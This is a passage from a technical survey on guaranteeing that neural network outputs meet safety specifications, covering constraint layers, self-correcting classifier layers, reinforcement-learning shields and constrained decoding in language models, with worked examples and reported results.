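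Transformers are a harder problem because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its slope can grow without limit as the input values grow. Replacing these products with negative squared distances gives a finite constant, but the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

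## How can a final layer keep every output inside the permitted set?

A constraint layer is a differentiable final layer that turns any raw output into a permitted one. In its strictest forms, it ensures that the network meets the specification whatever weights training produces. A Lipschitz limit does not rule out forbidden outputs, because it only restricts how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

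### Simple formulas

The softmax function turns raw numbers u₁, …, uₙ into probabilities:

yᵢ = e^(uᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ).

Every yᵢ is positive and the yᵢ add up to 1, whatever the raw numbers are. For example, (2, 1, 0) becomes about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09).

A sigmoid keeps a single output between limits a and b:

y = a + (b − a)/(1 + e^(−u)).

If a steering angle must stay between −30 and 30 degrees, a raw output of 1 becomes 13.9 degrees, and no raw output can produce an angle outside that range.

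Monotonicity is a condition on the outputs for two inputs, so the designer has to restrict the weights instead of adding a final layer. Suppose that a credit score must never fall when income rises and everything else stays the same. If the network uses e^θ as a weight wherever it would normally use θ, all its weights are positive. ReLU also never decreases as its input grows, so raising any of the network's inputs can't lower the score. The designer can lift the restriction on the first-layer weights of inputs other than income, but the weights in later layers have to stay positive.

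Such formulas exist for only a few kinds of permitted set. For instance, softmax can make the shares of a portfolio add up to 1 but can't also keep each share below 25 per cent.

### Projection onto a half-space

A linear constraint a · y ≤ b permits every point on one side of a flat boundary, a set called a half-space. Projection replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. The shortest path to the boundary runs at right angles to it, along the vector a, so the new point has the form y − ta. Setting a · (y − ta) = b gives t = (a · y − b)/‖a‖². An output that already satisfies the constraint should stay where it is, so the full formula is

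P(y) = y − [max(0, a · y − b)/‖a‖²] · a.

If the constraint is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and the raw output is (3, 1), then a = (1, 1) and ‖a‖² = 2. The outputs sum to 4, which exceeds the limit by 2, so t = 2/2 = 1 and the layer returns (3, 1) − t·a = (2, 0).

The layer's output P(y) is always permitted. If a · y ≤ b, then P(y) = y, which is permitted. Otherwise a · P(y) = a · y − (a · y − b) = b, which is also permitted. The proof does not depend on how the network computed y, so the constraint holds for any weights, before or after training. The vector a and the limit b can vary with the network's input x. If a rule has a precondition, the program applies the layer only when x satisfies that precondition. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so a careful designer would lower b by a small margin to allow for rounding error.

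### Why the gradient can vanish

Training adjusts the raw output by passing the gradient of the loss backwards through P. When the constraint is active, P multiplies the gradient by the matrix

I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²,

which removes the component along a. The reason is geometric. Raw outputs (3, 1), (4, 2) and (10, 8) all become (2, 0), so moving the raw output along (1, 1) has no effect on the result.

This can stop training at a wrong answer. Suppose the correct output is (1, −1), which the constraint permits, and the loss is half the squared distance to it. At (2, 0) the gradient of the loss is (1, 1). The projection reduces this gradient to (0, 0), so this example gives the network no signal to correct its output.

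Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026), in *DiffSlack*, argue that losing this component helps, because the remaining gradient follows the boundary instead of pushing against it. That argument holds when the correct answer lies on the boundary, but when the answer lies inside the permitted set, as in the example, training needs the missing component.

### Soft-radial projection

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, avoid the problem with a layer that never maps two raw outputs to the same point. The designer chooses an anchor u₀ strictly inside a convex permitted set. For a raw output u, the layer works as follows:

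1. If u is forbidden, find the point q where the straight line from u₀ to u leaves the permitted set. If u is permitted, let q = u.
2. Return u₀ + r · (q − u₀), where r is a number below 1 that grows with the distance between u and u₀.

One of their formulas for r is ε + (1 − ε)ρ/(ρ + λ), where ρ is the squared distance from u to u₀. This example uses ε = 0.1, λ = 1, the anchor (0, 0) and the same constraint as before. The line from the anchor to the raw output (3, 1) leaves the permitted set at q = (1.5, 0.5). Since ρ = 10, r is about 0.918 and the layer returns (1.377, 0.459). The raw output (6, 2) lies on the same line, so it has the same q, but its r is about 0.978 and the layer returns (1.467, 0.489).

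Schneider and Kuhn prove that the layer maps the whole space one-to-one onto the interior of the permitted set, and that its matrix of derivatives is invertible wherever that matrix exists. A non-zero gradient therefore never becomes exactly zero at those points, though it can become very small when the raw output is far outside the permitted set.

The layer has two drawbacks. Its outputs can approach the boundary but never reach it, and the best answer to many optimisation problems lies on the boundary. With the values above, the layer moves a raw output of length 10 to a point 99.1 per cent of the way from the anchor to the boundary. The layer also moves outputs that were already permitted, for example from (1, 0) to (0.55, 0), so it is unsuitable for correcting a network that was trained without it.

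In a portfolio test with 11 assets and a cap of 25 per cent on each, soft-radial projection achieved a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for ordinary projection. RAYEN, an earlier layer that returns q itself, achieved 0.60. In a second test, which distributed ride-sharing cars over 150 zones, soft-radial projection and RAYEN both served 84 per cent of demand, compared with 72 per cent for ordinary projection. RAYEN matched soft-radial projection in this test even though it also maps many raw outputs to one point, so a vanishing gradient doesn't always reduce performance.

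### Solving an optimisation problem in the layer

When there are several linear constraints, projecting an output onto the half-space for one may violate another. OptNet, which Amos and Kolter introduced in 2017, handles all the constraints together by solving a quadratic program inside the network. It can project a raw output y, for example, by finding the z that minimises ½‖z − y‖² subject to Az ≤ b. It computes the gradient by differentiating the equations that hold at the solution, so it doesn't need to backpropagate through every step of the solver.

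A final layer can use a solver to keep every output inside the permitted set, provided that at least one output satisfies all the constraints. The guarantee is only as accurate as the solver. The main drawback is speed, because the network has to solve a new problem for every input, in training and in use.

*T-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster approximate method based on the half-space formula. The layer first satisfies all the equalities, and from then on moves only in directions that preserve them. It then repeatedly draws a random sample of inequalities and projects onto the most violated one in the sample. Once this process converges, the inequalities hold, in practice to within a tolerance.

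### Completion and correction

*DC3* (2021) describes a method for fast approximate answers that also covers nonlinear constraints. The name stands for Deep Constraint Completion and Correction. *SOMTP* (2024), a paper on planning robot movements, sets out its two steps:

1. Completion: the network outputs only some of the variables, and the layer calculates the rest from the equality constraints.
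2. Correction: the layer takes gradient steps that reduce the squared violation of the inequalities, and adjusts the calculated variables to match.

Suppose y₁ + y₂ must equal 4 and y₁ must not exceed 2. If the network outputs y₁ = 3, completion gives y₂ = 1. The squared violation is (y₁ − 2)², whose derivative at 3 is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the correction moves the output to (2.8, 1.2). Each step reduces the remaining violation by a fifth, so it falls from 1 to 0.107 after ten steps and 0.000014 after fifty, but never reaches zero.

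DC3 therefore guarantees the inequalities only in the limit, and Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) note in *HardNet++* that this guarantee covers only linear constraints. Training still relies on penalties. The loss in *Diffusion-based learning framework for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Weighted Bootstrapped Refinement* (2025), which uses DC3 for comparison, adds squared violations of both kinds of constraint to the objective, each with weight 5.

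### Exact formulas for linear constraints

*HardNet* (2024) presents a layer that enforces several linear constraints without a solver. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, state its formula for constraints of the form b₁(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ b₂(x):

P(y) = y + A⁺ · [ReLU(b₁ − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − b₂)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Because AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides by A shows that the layer moves each entry of Ay to the nearest value within its limits. The result isn't always the permitted point nearest to y. If we add the constraint y₁ ≤ 4 to y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, the layer changes the raw output (3, 1) to (3, −1), because y₁ is already within its limit and stays the same. The nearest permitted point is (2, 0).

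The formula works only if the rows of A are linearly independent, so there can't be more two-sided constraints than outputs. The three constraints y₁ ≤ 1, y₂ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 on two outputs break this condition. AAᵀ then has no inverse, and using the pseudoinverse of A turns the raw output (1, 1) into about (0.67, 0.67), whose sum of about 1.33 still exceeds the limit of 1.

CAffNet, a layer from Zhao and colleagues (May 2026), removes this restriction. If the raw output is permitted, the layer returns it. Otherwise, for each subset of the constraints no larger than the number of outputs, it projects the raw output onto the points where those constraints hold with equality. It discards any projection that breaks another constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output. In the example, projecting onto y₁ + y₂ = 1 gives (0.5, 0.5), which satisfies all three constraints.

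At least one result is always permitted, because every non-empty set defined by linear inequalities has a smallest face, such as a corner. A suitable subset of the inequalities, treated as equations, describes that face exactly, so every point that satisfies those equations is permitted. A second trained network can shift each projected point along its face, so the layer isn't limited to the nearest point.

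The drawback is that the number of subsets grows quickly. Five outputs and 11 inequalities give 1,023 subsets, and 20 outputs and 40 inequalities give about 620 billion. A lighter version uses only single inequalities and the largest subsets, which reduces these numbers to 473 and about 138 billion. This helps with small problems but not with large ones.

### Nonlinear constraints

For nonlinear constraints there is usually no exact formula. HardNet++, which Goertzen and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces the constraints with linear approximations at the current output, takes a step towards satisfying them, and repeats. With J for the matrix of the constraints' derivatives and r(y) for the vector of violations, each step is

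y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y).

The positive number ε shortens the steps and ensures that the inverse exists. For the constraint y² ≤ 1 with ε = 0.3, four steps take a raw output of 3 to 1.678, 1.151, 1.017 and then 1.001. Further steps bring it as close to 1 as desired, but it always stays slightly above 1.

Goertzen and colleagues prove that ½‖r(y)‖² shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, provided that ε is large enough and the constraints are smooth. They also assume that the slope is steep enough wherever a constraint is violated, so that the process can't get stuck. This assumption can fail in their experiment, in which a vehicle must stay outside an ellipse. The constraint has zero slope at the centre of the ellipse, so the process would not change a planned path that runs exactly through the centre and satisfies the other constraints.

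DiffSlack, from June 2026, converts each inequality g(y) ≤ 0 into the equation g(y) + s² = 0 and has the network predict both y and s. Any solution satisfies the inequality because g(y) = −s² is never positive. Its final layer takes at most 50 steps towards a solution and stops early if the error falls below 0.001. Wang and colleagues show that these steps converge only from a starting point near a solution, so they first train the network with a penalty to bring its outputs close enough.

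### Either-or constraints

Many rules permit an output if it lies in any one of several sets. For example, the ACAS Xu property φ₃, in Leino and colleagues' version, requires at least one of the four turns to score at least as high as "clear of conflict", where the highest-scoring advisory is selected. The outputs that meet this condition for a given turn form a half-space, and the permitted set is the union of the four half-spaces.

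MultiplexNet, which Hoernle and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the network a separate output formula for each alternative and trains it to choose between them. Each formula satisfies its own alternative, so the rule holds whichever one the network chooses. Pal and Li (2026) point out in *DisjunctiveNet* that MultiplexNet handles only rules that are the same for every input, which excludes rules like φ₃ that have a precondition.

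DisjunctiveNet, from May 2026, covers rules that depend on the input. Suppose that the permitted outputs are those from 0 to 3 and from 7 to 10, and that the raw output is 4.5. The smallest convex set containing both intervals runs from 0 to 10, so projecting onto it would leave 4.5 unchanged. Pal and Li therefore add the distance to the raw output as a second variable before they form the convex set:

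1. For each interval, take all pairs (y, η) in which y lies in the interval and η is at least |y − 4.5|.
2. Form the smallest convex set that contains the pairs from both intervals.
3. Find the pair in this set with the smallest η.

The lowest pair is (3, 1.5), so the layer returns 3. This works because the third step is a linear program, which always has a solution at a corner of the set, and every corner belongs to one of the original intervals.

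The guarantee depends on the solver returning a corner. If the raw output is 5, the pairs (3, 2) and (7, 2) are equally good, and so is every pair between them, including the forbidden (5, 2). The simplex algorithm returns a corner, but some other solvers may return one of the pairs in between.

When several rules apply at once, the exact method considers every combination of their alternatives. Seven rules with four alternatives each give 16,384 combinations, although many may be impossible and can be discarded. Handling each rule separately avoids these combinations but no longer guarantees that the output satisfies every rule. If the active rules contradict one another, no layer can satisfy them all, and DisjunctiveNet returns the raw output.

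### Rules for part of the input space

If a layer applies only where the precondition holds, the output can jump at the edge of that region. An early design by Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, makes the transition gradual. With a single rule, it combines an unrestricted predictor G₀ with a predictor G₁ that always satisfies the postcondition:

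F(x) = s(x) · G₀(x) + (1 − s(x)) · G₁(x).

The function s is zero throughout the region where the rule applies and approaches 1 far away from it. One choice is s = 1 − exp(−d²), where d is the distance to the region. With this choice, G₀ contributes 22 per cent of the output at d = 0.5.

With several rules, the design has a predictor for every combination of rules that can apply together, so c rules need up to 2ᶜ predictors. At any input covered by a rule, every predictor that might break that rule has zero weight. The output is therefore a weighted average of permitted outputs, which is itself permitted if the permitted set is convex. This proof holds before, during and after training.

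Mell and colleagues tested the design on VerticalCAS, a simplified system that issues advisories to aircraft to climb or descend. The rule forbids any advisory after which a collision might become unavoidable. The set of permitted outputs isn't convex, so they enforced a stricter convex version. An ordinary network broke the rule on 0.22 per cent of inputs in one data set and 0.20 per cent in another, while the safe predictor never broke it. The safe predictor's accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary network's on the first data set (96.69 per cent compared with 96.87) and slightly higher on the second (94.78 per cent compared with 93.89).

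### What a constrained network can represent

Large enough ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, a result known as universal approximation. Zhao and colleagues prove a version for CAffNet, in which networks with the layer can approximate every continuous function that satisfies the constraints, provided that A(x) and b(x) are continuous and every input has at least one permitted output. Similar theorems hold for HardNet and, when the permitted set is fixed and convex, for soft-radial projection.

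For ordinary projection onto a convex set, the proof is short. Projection never increases the distance between two points. If h is a permitted function and the raw network g stays within 0.01 of it, then

‖P(g(x)) − h(x)‖ = ‖P(g(x)) − P(h(x))‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − h(x)‖ ≤ 0.01.

The layer therefore doesn't make the approximation worse. Like the theorem about interval bounds, these results don't show that the network is small or that training will find it. The vanishing-gradient example shows that training can stop at a wrong answer even though a network that gives the right answer exists. The theorems also cover only functions that obey the constraints, so they don't help when training labels conflict with the rule.

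### Penalties and constraint layers on the same task

Zhu and colleagues trained networks to solve quadratic programs with 100 variables, 50 equalities and up to 150 inequalities. The next table gives their results for 130 inequalities, with times in milliseconds per problem. A lower objective is better. After training, the penalty network also used gradient steps to reduce violations.

| Method | Objective | Largest equality violation | Largest inequality violation | Time |
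|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −10.32 | 0.352 | 0 | 2.6 |
| OptNet | −10.25 | 0 | 0 | 450.6 |
| DC3 | −9.45 | 0 | 0.002 | 109.0 |
| T-SKM-Net | −10.23 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| OSQP (ordinary solver) | −12.73 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

The penalty network had the lowest objective of the four networks, and it also beat OptNet on problems with 30, 50 and 150 inequalities. But its answers broke the equality constraints, which may be why its objective was lower. OSQP found much better answers than any of the networks and took about as long as the fastest one, so there was no reason to use a network for this task.

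The case for a network is stronger when the alternative is slow. T-SKM-Net took about 5 milliseconds to distribute electricity generation over a 118-node grid, while the program pandapower took 141 milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues didn't report a time for OSQP on this problem.

Zhao and colleagues compared CAffNet against a penalty of 100 times the violation. One task was to solve small optimisation problems with five variables, and the other was to steer a wheeled robot past three obstacles to a goal. Lower objectives are again better, and the times are for the whole test set.

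| Task | Method | Objective | Violated constraints | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Penalty | −0.176 | 100% of equalities | 1.2 |
| Optimisation | CAffNet | −0.343 | 0 | 1,298 |
| Optimisation | IPOPT (ordinary solver) | −0.349 | 0 | 25,707 |
| Robot | Penalty | 438,000 | 2.6% | 43 |
| Robot | CAffNet | 862,000 | 0 | 1,563 |

CAffNet did better on the optimisation task in both respects, though it took about 1,100 times as long as the penalty network. On the robot task, the penalty network's objective value was about half of CAffNet's (lower is better). The objective measures distance from the goal and control effort but ignores collisions, so driving through an obstacle can lower it. In the run Zhao and colleagues illustrate, the robot with the penalty network hit an obstacle and ended far from the goal, while CAffNet's robot arrived close to it. When they added the layer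 only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle. The network needs to train with the layer in place so it can adapt to the corrections.

With nonlinear constraints, a layer can improve the objective and still leave violations. Goertzen and colleagues trained networks to plan a vehicle's next ten steps, using either a penalty or one of two layers, HardNet++ and DC3, and tested them from 100 starting positions. On average, the objective was 1.4 per cent worse than an ordinary solver's with HardNet++, 13.6 per cent worse with DC3 and 24.8 per cent worse with the penalty. The largest violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.006 with HardNet++, 0.045 with the penalty and 0.066 with DC3. DC3 satisfied the vehicle's equations of motion exactly, but HardNet++ violated them by up to 0.058. The comparison doesn't include run times.

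Wang and colleagues tested path planning with 200 nonlinear constraints on 20,000 scenes. A network trained with a penalty found a collision-free path in 72.7 per cent of them, at 0.2 milliseconds per scene. DiffSlack succeeded in 93.8 per cent and took 98 milliseconds. The penalty network had learned from expert paths and DiffSlack from rougher guidance, but in a separate experiment projection raised the success rate with both kinds of training data. The remaining failures show that a layer with a limited number of steps doesn't guarantee a permitted output for all weights. Hybrid A*, a classical search method, succeeded in 98.8 per cent but took 12 seconds per scene.

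A guaranteed rule can also lower accuracy if the rule is unreliable. Pal and Li classified blood cells by their gene activity, with rules such as "if this marker gene is active, at least one of these cell types must receive a high probability". With little training data, DisjunctiveNet was more accurate than a network without rules. With more data, the network without rules became the most accurate, although it broke the rules far more often. In a separate task of controlling a cooling system, DisjunctiveNet satisfied every rule and had a much lower prediction error than a penalty network, even on inputs unlike the training data, but it took 28.6 milliseconds per input, compared with less than a thousandth of a millisecond for the penalty network.

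## How can code around a network correct its unsafe outputs?

Many safety rules for classifiers concern only the order of the output scores. Program code can enforce such a rule by rearranging the scores after the network computes them, without retraining the network or projecting the scores onto a continuous set. Leino and colleagues wrote a program transformer that does this. It takes any classifier and a set of ordering constraints, and adds a self-correcting layer to the end of the classifier so that it meets the constraints whatever the network's weights are.

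An ordering constraint has a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the scores. The postcondition consists of comparisons such as y₁ < y₀, joined by "and" and "or". Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties have this form, and the tenth sets a numerical limit on a score. The precondition can be any condition a program can check for a given input, because the layer tests only the current input, while a verifier must cover every input in a region at once.

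### Reordering the scores

For an input x and the network's scores y, the layer works as follows:

1. Find the constraints whose preconditions x satisfies. If y already meets all their postconditions, return y unchanged.
2. Otherwise, rewrite these postconditions as a list of alternatives, each a set of comparisons that must all hold. Put the alternatives that let the network's top class stay on top at the front of the list.
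3. Draw a graph for the first alternative, with a node for each class and an arrow from class i to class j if i must score higher than j. If the arrows form a cycle, no ordering can satisfy the alternative, so try the next one. If every alternative fails, return no answer.
4. List the classes in an order that agrees with all the arrows, with the network's top class first if the arrows allow it.
5. Sort the original scores from highest to lowest and assign them to the classes in that order.

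For example, the comparisons y₀ < y₁, y₁ < y₂ and y₂ < y₀ form a cycle, which would require each class to score higher than itself.

Leino and colleagues illustrate the procedure with their φ₂ example, which requires that "clear of conflict", here class 0, not have the lowest score. The network returns [100, 900, 300, 140, 500], so class 0 violates this requirement. There are four alternatives, each of which puts one of the other classes below class 0. The alternative y₁ < y₀ goes to the end of the list because class 1 would no longer have the highest score.

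Suppose that the layer picks y₂ < y₀. The graph has one arrow, from class 0 to class 2, and no cycle. One order that agrees with it is 1, 4, 0, 2, 3. The sorted scores are 900, 500, 300, 140 and 100, so class 1 gets 900, class 4 gets 500, class 0 gets 300, class 2 gets 140 and class 3 gets 100. The layer returns

[300, 900, 140, 100, 500].

"Clear of conflict" no longer has the lowest score, and class 1 is still the top class.

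### What the layer guarantees

The safety theorem guarantees that the corrected output satisfies all the active constraints at every input where some ordering of the scores can satisfy them all. If class i must score higher than class j, the arrow from i to j puts i earlier in the order, so i receives the higher of the two scores. This argument holds however the network computed y, but it assumes that no two scores are equal, so a program also needs a rule for breaking ties.

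The layer fails to return an answer only where the constraints contradict one another. For example, if one constraint requires y₀ < y₁ for x ≤ 0.5 and another requires y₁ < y₀ for x ≥ 0.5, they contradict each other only at x = 0.5, where both apply.

A second theorem shows that the layer has a property Leino and colleagues call transparency, which means it keeps the network's top class whenever at least one permitted ordering has that class on top. The corrected classifier is therefore right wherever the original was right, as long as the constraints never rule out the correct class. At any input where they do, safety takes precedence and the classifier's answer counts as wrong.

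Transparency doesn't preserve the ranking below the top class. In the φ₂ example, swapping the two lowest scores would have been enough to correct the output, but the published correction raises the score for "clear of conflict" from 100 to 300. Because ACAS Xu also uses the lower scores, such a change could alter the manoeuvre. Accuracy figures that count only the top class would not reflect this change.

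### Results and running time

After correction, all 45 ACAS Xu networks were safe for the nine properties that the layer can express, with 100 per cent accuracy. On Collision Detection, the corrected network satisfied all 500 properties, which neither the original network nor ART had achieved, and its accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent.

Leino and colleagues made up a stricter rule for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes in 20 groups of five. The rule requires the five highest scores to all belong to the same group as the top class. The original network broke this rule on about 98 per cent of inputs. The layer removed every violation without changing the top class for any input.

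| Classifier | Classes | Weights | Added time per input | Increase in prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | about 13,000 | 0.26 ms | under 8× |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 100 | about 1 million | 0.77 ms | about 12× |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 100 | about 24 million | 0.82 ms | about 6× |

The time the layer adds barely depends on the size of the network, because the layer works only with the input, the scores and the constraints. ResNet-50 has about 24 times as many weights as the small network, but the layer takes almost the same time on both. Since ResNet-50 itself is slower, the layer increases its running time by a smaller percentage.

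The constraints can make the layer slow. If the postcondition of constraint i has pᵢ alternatives, the active constraints together can produce p₁ × p₂ × … combinations. Four constraints with four alternatives each give 256, and ten give more than a million. The program generates the combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works, so in tests on artificial data the number of constraints had little effect on the running time, and only the number of classes clearly increased it. In the worst case, however, deciding whether a set of ordering constraints has a solution is NP-complete.

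### Objections to the self-correcting layer

The extra fraction of a millisecond is unlikely to matter on the desktop graphics card that Leino and colleagues used, but they did not measure it on certified avionics hardware.

On ACAS Xu, as in the ART experiments, the original networks supplied the test labels, so their own accuracy was 100 per cent by definition. The corrected networks' perfect accuracy therefore shows that the layer never changed the top advisory on a test input, but not that the advisory was right. None of these inputs involved a violation that would have forced a change, such as the known fault in φ₈. If one had, replacing the forbidden advisory would have counted as an error.

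The other two tests also provide little evidence about conflicts between safety and accuracy. The CIFAR-100 rule never conflicts with the top class, because the layer can always move up the other four classes in its group. In Collision Detection, the corrected network works like a lookup table inside the 500 boxes that the properties cover and gains no robustness around new inputs.

That limitation comes from the kind of specification the layer accepts. The layer cannot enforce a limit on a steering angle or a rule that compares the network's outputs on two arbitrary inputs. For the specifications it does accept, the layer is useful when a network is already trained and its rules allow more than one output. For instance, when φ₃ forbids "clear of conflict", the published sorting procedure puts the highest-scoring turn first, so the network's training still determines the choice of turn.

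The layer is differentiable, so a network trained with it could in principle learn to work with its corrections. Leino and colleagues tried a simple version of this and found no clear advantage over adding the layer after training.

### Shields for controllers

Code that corrects a controller's unsafe actions is called a shield. It needs a model of what each action does, because an action that causes no harm now can lead to a state from which an accident is unavoidable.

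Suppose that a car is driving towards a wall. At each step it can lower its speed by 1, keep it, or raise it by 1, and it then moves forward by its new speed. If it brakes at every step from speed v, it travels another

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

metres before it stops. It can avoid the wall only if it is further away than that. At speed 3 and a distance of 6 metres, keeping the speed would bring the car to 3 metres, which is exactly its stopping distance, so it would hit the wall. A shield must allow only braking here. A check that looked one step ahead would allow the car to keep its speed, because the collision comes later.

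For systems without a simple formula, a program can start with the set of accident states and repeatedly add any state where every available action might lead into the set, until the set stops growing. The shield then blocks any action that might lead into the set.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The shield works independently of the learning algorithm, so it protects the agent both during and after training. In the paper's experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones. The main drawback was that shielding required at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. If the car's real brakes are weaker than those in the model, the proof does not apply to the real car.

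Recent software makes a shield easier to build when the rules of the environment are known. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically generates a model of a simulated grid world and computes the risk of every action in every state.

The guarantee is weaker if the rules are unknown. The method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model that allows for uncertainty in its probabilities, and guarantees safety with high confidence instead of certainty. The paper's experiments show that shields can violate safety if they treat estimated probabilities as exact. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents a shield with learned probabilities, but the designer must already know all the states and the possible transitions between them.

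Other shields don't need a complete model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that an earlier type checks only one or a few steps ahead. Their replacement learns to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) also depends on how accurately a learned component estimates future risk. These methods can make training much safer, but an error in the learned estimate can let an unsafe action through.

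A shield also has to replace the action it blocks. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) criticise the common practice of choosing a safe action at random or switching to a fixed backup controller, because neither takes later performance into account. They instead simulate the consequences of the safe actions. In grid worlds, looking a few steps ahead was often enough to find the best path.

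### Projecting a controller's weights

Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, move the correction from the controller's actions to its weights. Their method relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space. In any one region, the controller's action for state x is Kx + b, for some matrix K and vector b. The method has four steps:

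1. Divide the state space into boxes, and the possible values of K and b into groups.
2. Use a model of the system to compute, for each box and group, a set that contains every state the system could reach in one step.
3. Work backwards from the obstacles, as for a shield, and discard every box from which no group is safe.
4. Train a small network for each remaining box. Then solve a linear program that changes the output layer's weights so that K and b belong to a safe group in every linear region that overlaps the box.

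The linear program keeps changes to the controller's actions small. It can leave the hidden layers unchanged because only they determine where the linear regions lie. A final piece of code selects the network for the box that contains the current state.

Sun and Shoukry prove that the combined controller keeps the system out of obstacles at every time step if the system starts in one of the remaining boxes. The proof holds for any hidden-layer weights, but the projection must run again after each further round of training. The controller then needs no safety check at run time.

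Projection does not guarantee that the controller reaches its goal, since a robot that circles forever in open space is also safe. To prove that the robot arrives, the designer must show that each local network moves every state in its box to a box nearer the goal. This requires checking the trained networks and retraining any that fail.

In simulation, a wheeled robot avoided all obstacles and reached its goal in every run shown. Networks trained on the same examples without projection hit obstacles from some starting points, even with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The method, with a margin for errors in the model, also worked on a small robotic car.

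The number of boxes limits the method to systems with few state variables. In a test on simple linear systems, the number of boxes rose from 69 in two dimensions to 17,664 in ten, and the time to compute the transitions between them rose from 0.7 seconds to 2.7 hours.

### Masking tokens in language models

Code can also control the output of a language model, which writes text one token at a time. Given the text s so far, the model assigns a probability p(t | s) to every possible next token t. Constrained decoding allows only tokens after which the text can still become a valid output. If α(s) is the total probability of these tokens, the program samples from

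q(t | s) = p(t | s)/α(s) for allowed tokens, and q(t | s) = 0 for all others.

The empty text can be extended into a valid output, every allowed token preserves this property, and the program lets the model stop only when the text is complete and valid. Any finished output is therefore valid, whatever the model's weights. However, the model may never finish. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes endless spaces in JSON, a common data format, because the grammar always permits another space.

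A grammar can enforce matching brackets or the layout of a data file, but it does not prevent most compilation errors in generated code. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that only 6 per cent of compilation errors in TypeScript programs were syntax errors. The other 94 per cent broke the type rules, for instance by using a number where the language requires text.

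An ordinary compiler can't be used to choose the next token, because it checks only complete programs, so Mündler and colleagues built a checker for unfinished ones. Suppose the unfinished program ends in "parseInt(num", where num is a number and parseInt needs text. The checker searches for operations that turn a number into text. It allows ".toString()" but rejects a comma, which would end the argument while it still has the wrong type.

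Testing every token in the vocabulary this way was so slow that every task timed out after five minutes. The program instead samples a token and checks only that one, sampling again if it fails. With the smallest model, the first token passed 99.4 per cent of the time. The constraints still increased the median time per task by 39 per cent on the HumanEval benchmark and 52 per cent on MBPP.

### Checkers that reject valid programs

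Mündler and colleagues report that their constraints reduced compilation errors by 75 per cent on HumanEval and 56 per cent on MBPP when the task was to write a program from a description. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5 per cent in relative terms. Because the checker covers only part of TypeScript, they kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the rest, so the constraints could not break a program that already worked.

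*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) used the same six models and applied the same checker to every program from the start. Constrained decoding produced significantly fewer correct programs in 22 of 24 comparisons. On HumanEval, for example, the strongest model's share of correct programs fell from 82.3 to 72.3 per cent at the lowest randomness setting. Apart from runs that exceeded the time or length limit, only 0.69 per cent of constrained programs were invalid, so the checker mostly worked as intended.

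The checker also rejected valid code. Without constraints, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker rejected 982 of them. One called a function named isPalindrome before defining it, which TypeScript permits. When the checker blocked the rest of this name after "is", the model wrote isNaN, an existing function with a different purpose, so the resulting program was valid but wrong. In other runs, the same substitution led to endless repetition.

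Training the models to write code that the checker accepts reduced the drop in scores caused by the constraints. The strongest model's HumanEval score with constraints rose from 72.3 to 77.6 per cent, still below the 82.0 per cent it reached without them.

Biagiola and colleagues then tested a complete grammar for TOML, a simple configuration file format, and a version of that grammar that forbids the optional space before an equals sign. The table shows the percentage of files that matched the reference exactly.

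| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80 billion | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model most and made no difference to the strongest, which rarely makes syntax errors. Forbidding one harmless space greatly worsened the strongest model's results, mainly because 97 per cent of its runs exceeded a limit. A designer who restricts spaces to prevent endless repetition could therefore cause a different failure. Even the complete grammar allows some invalid files because it does not detect duplicate keys.

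### How masking changes the probabilities

Masking can favour poor outputs even when the checker accepts every valid one. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates this with a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output must contain exactly one 1. The valid outputs, 001, 010 and 100, are equally likely under the model, so each should have probability 1/3.

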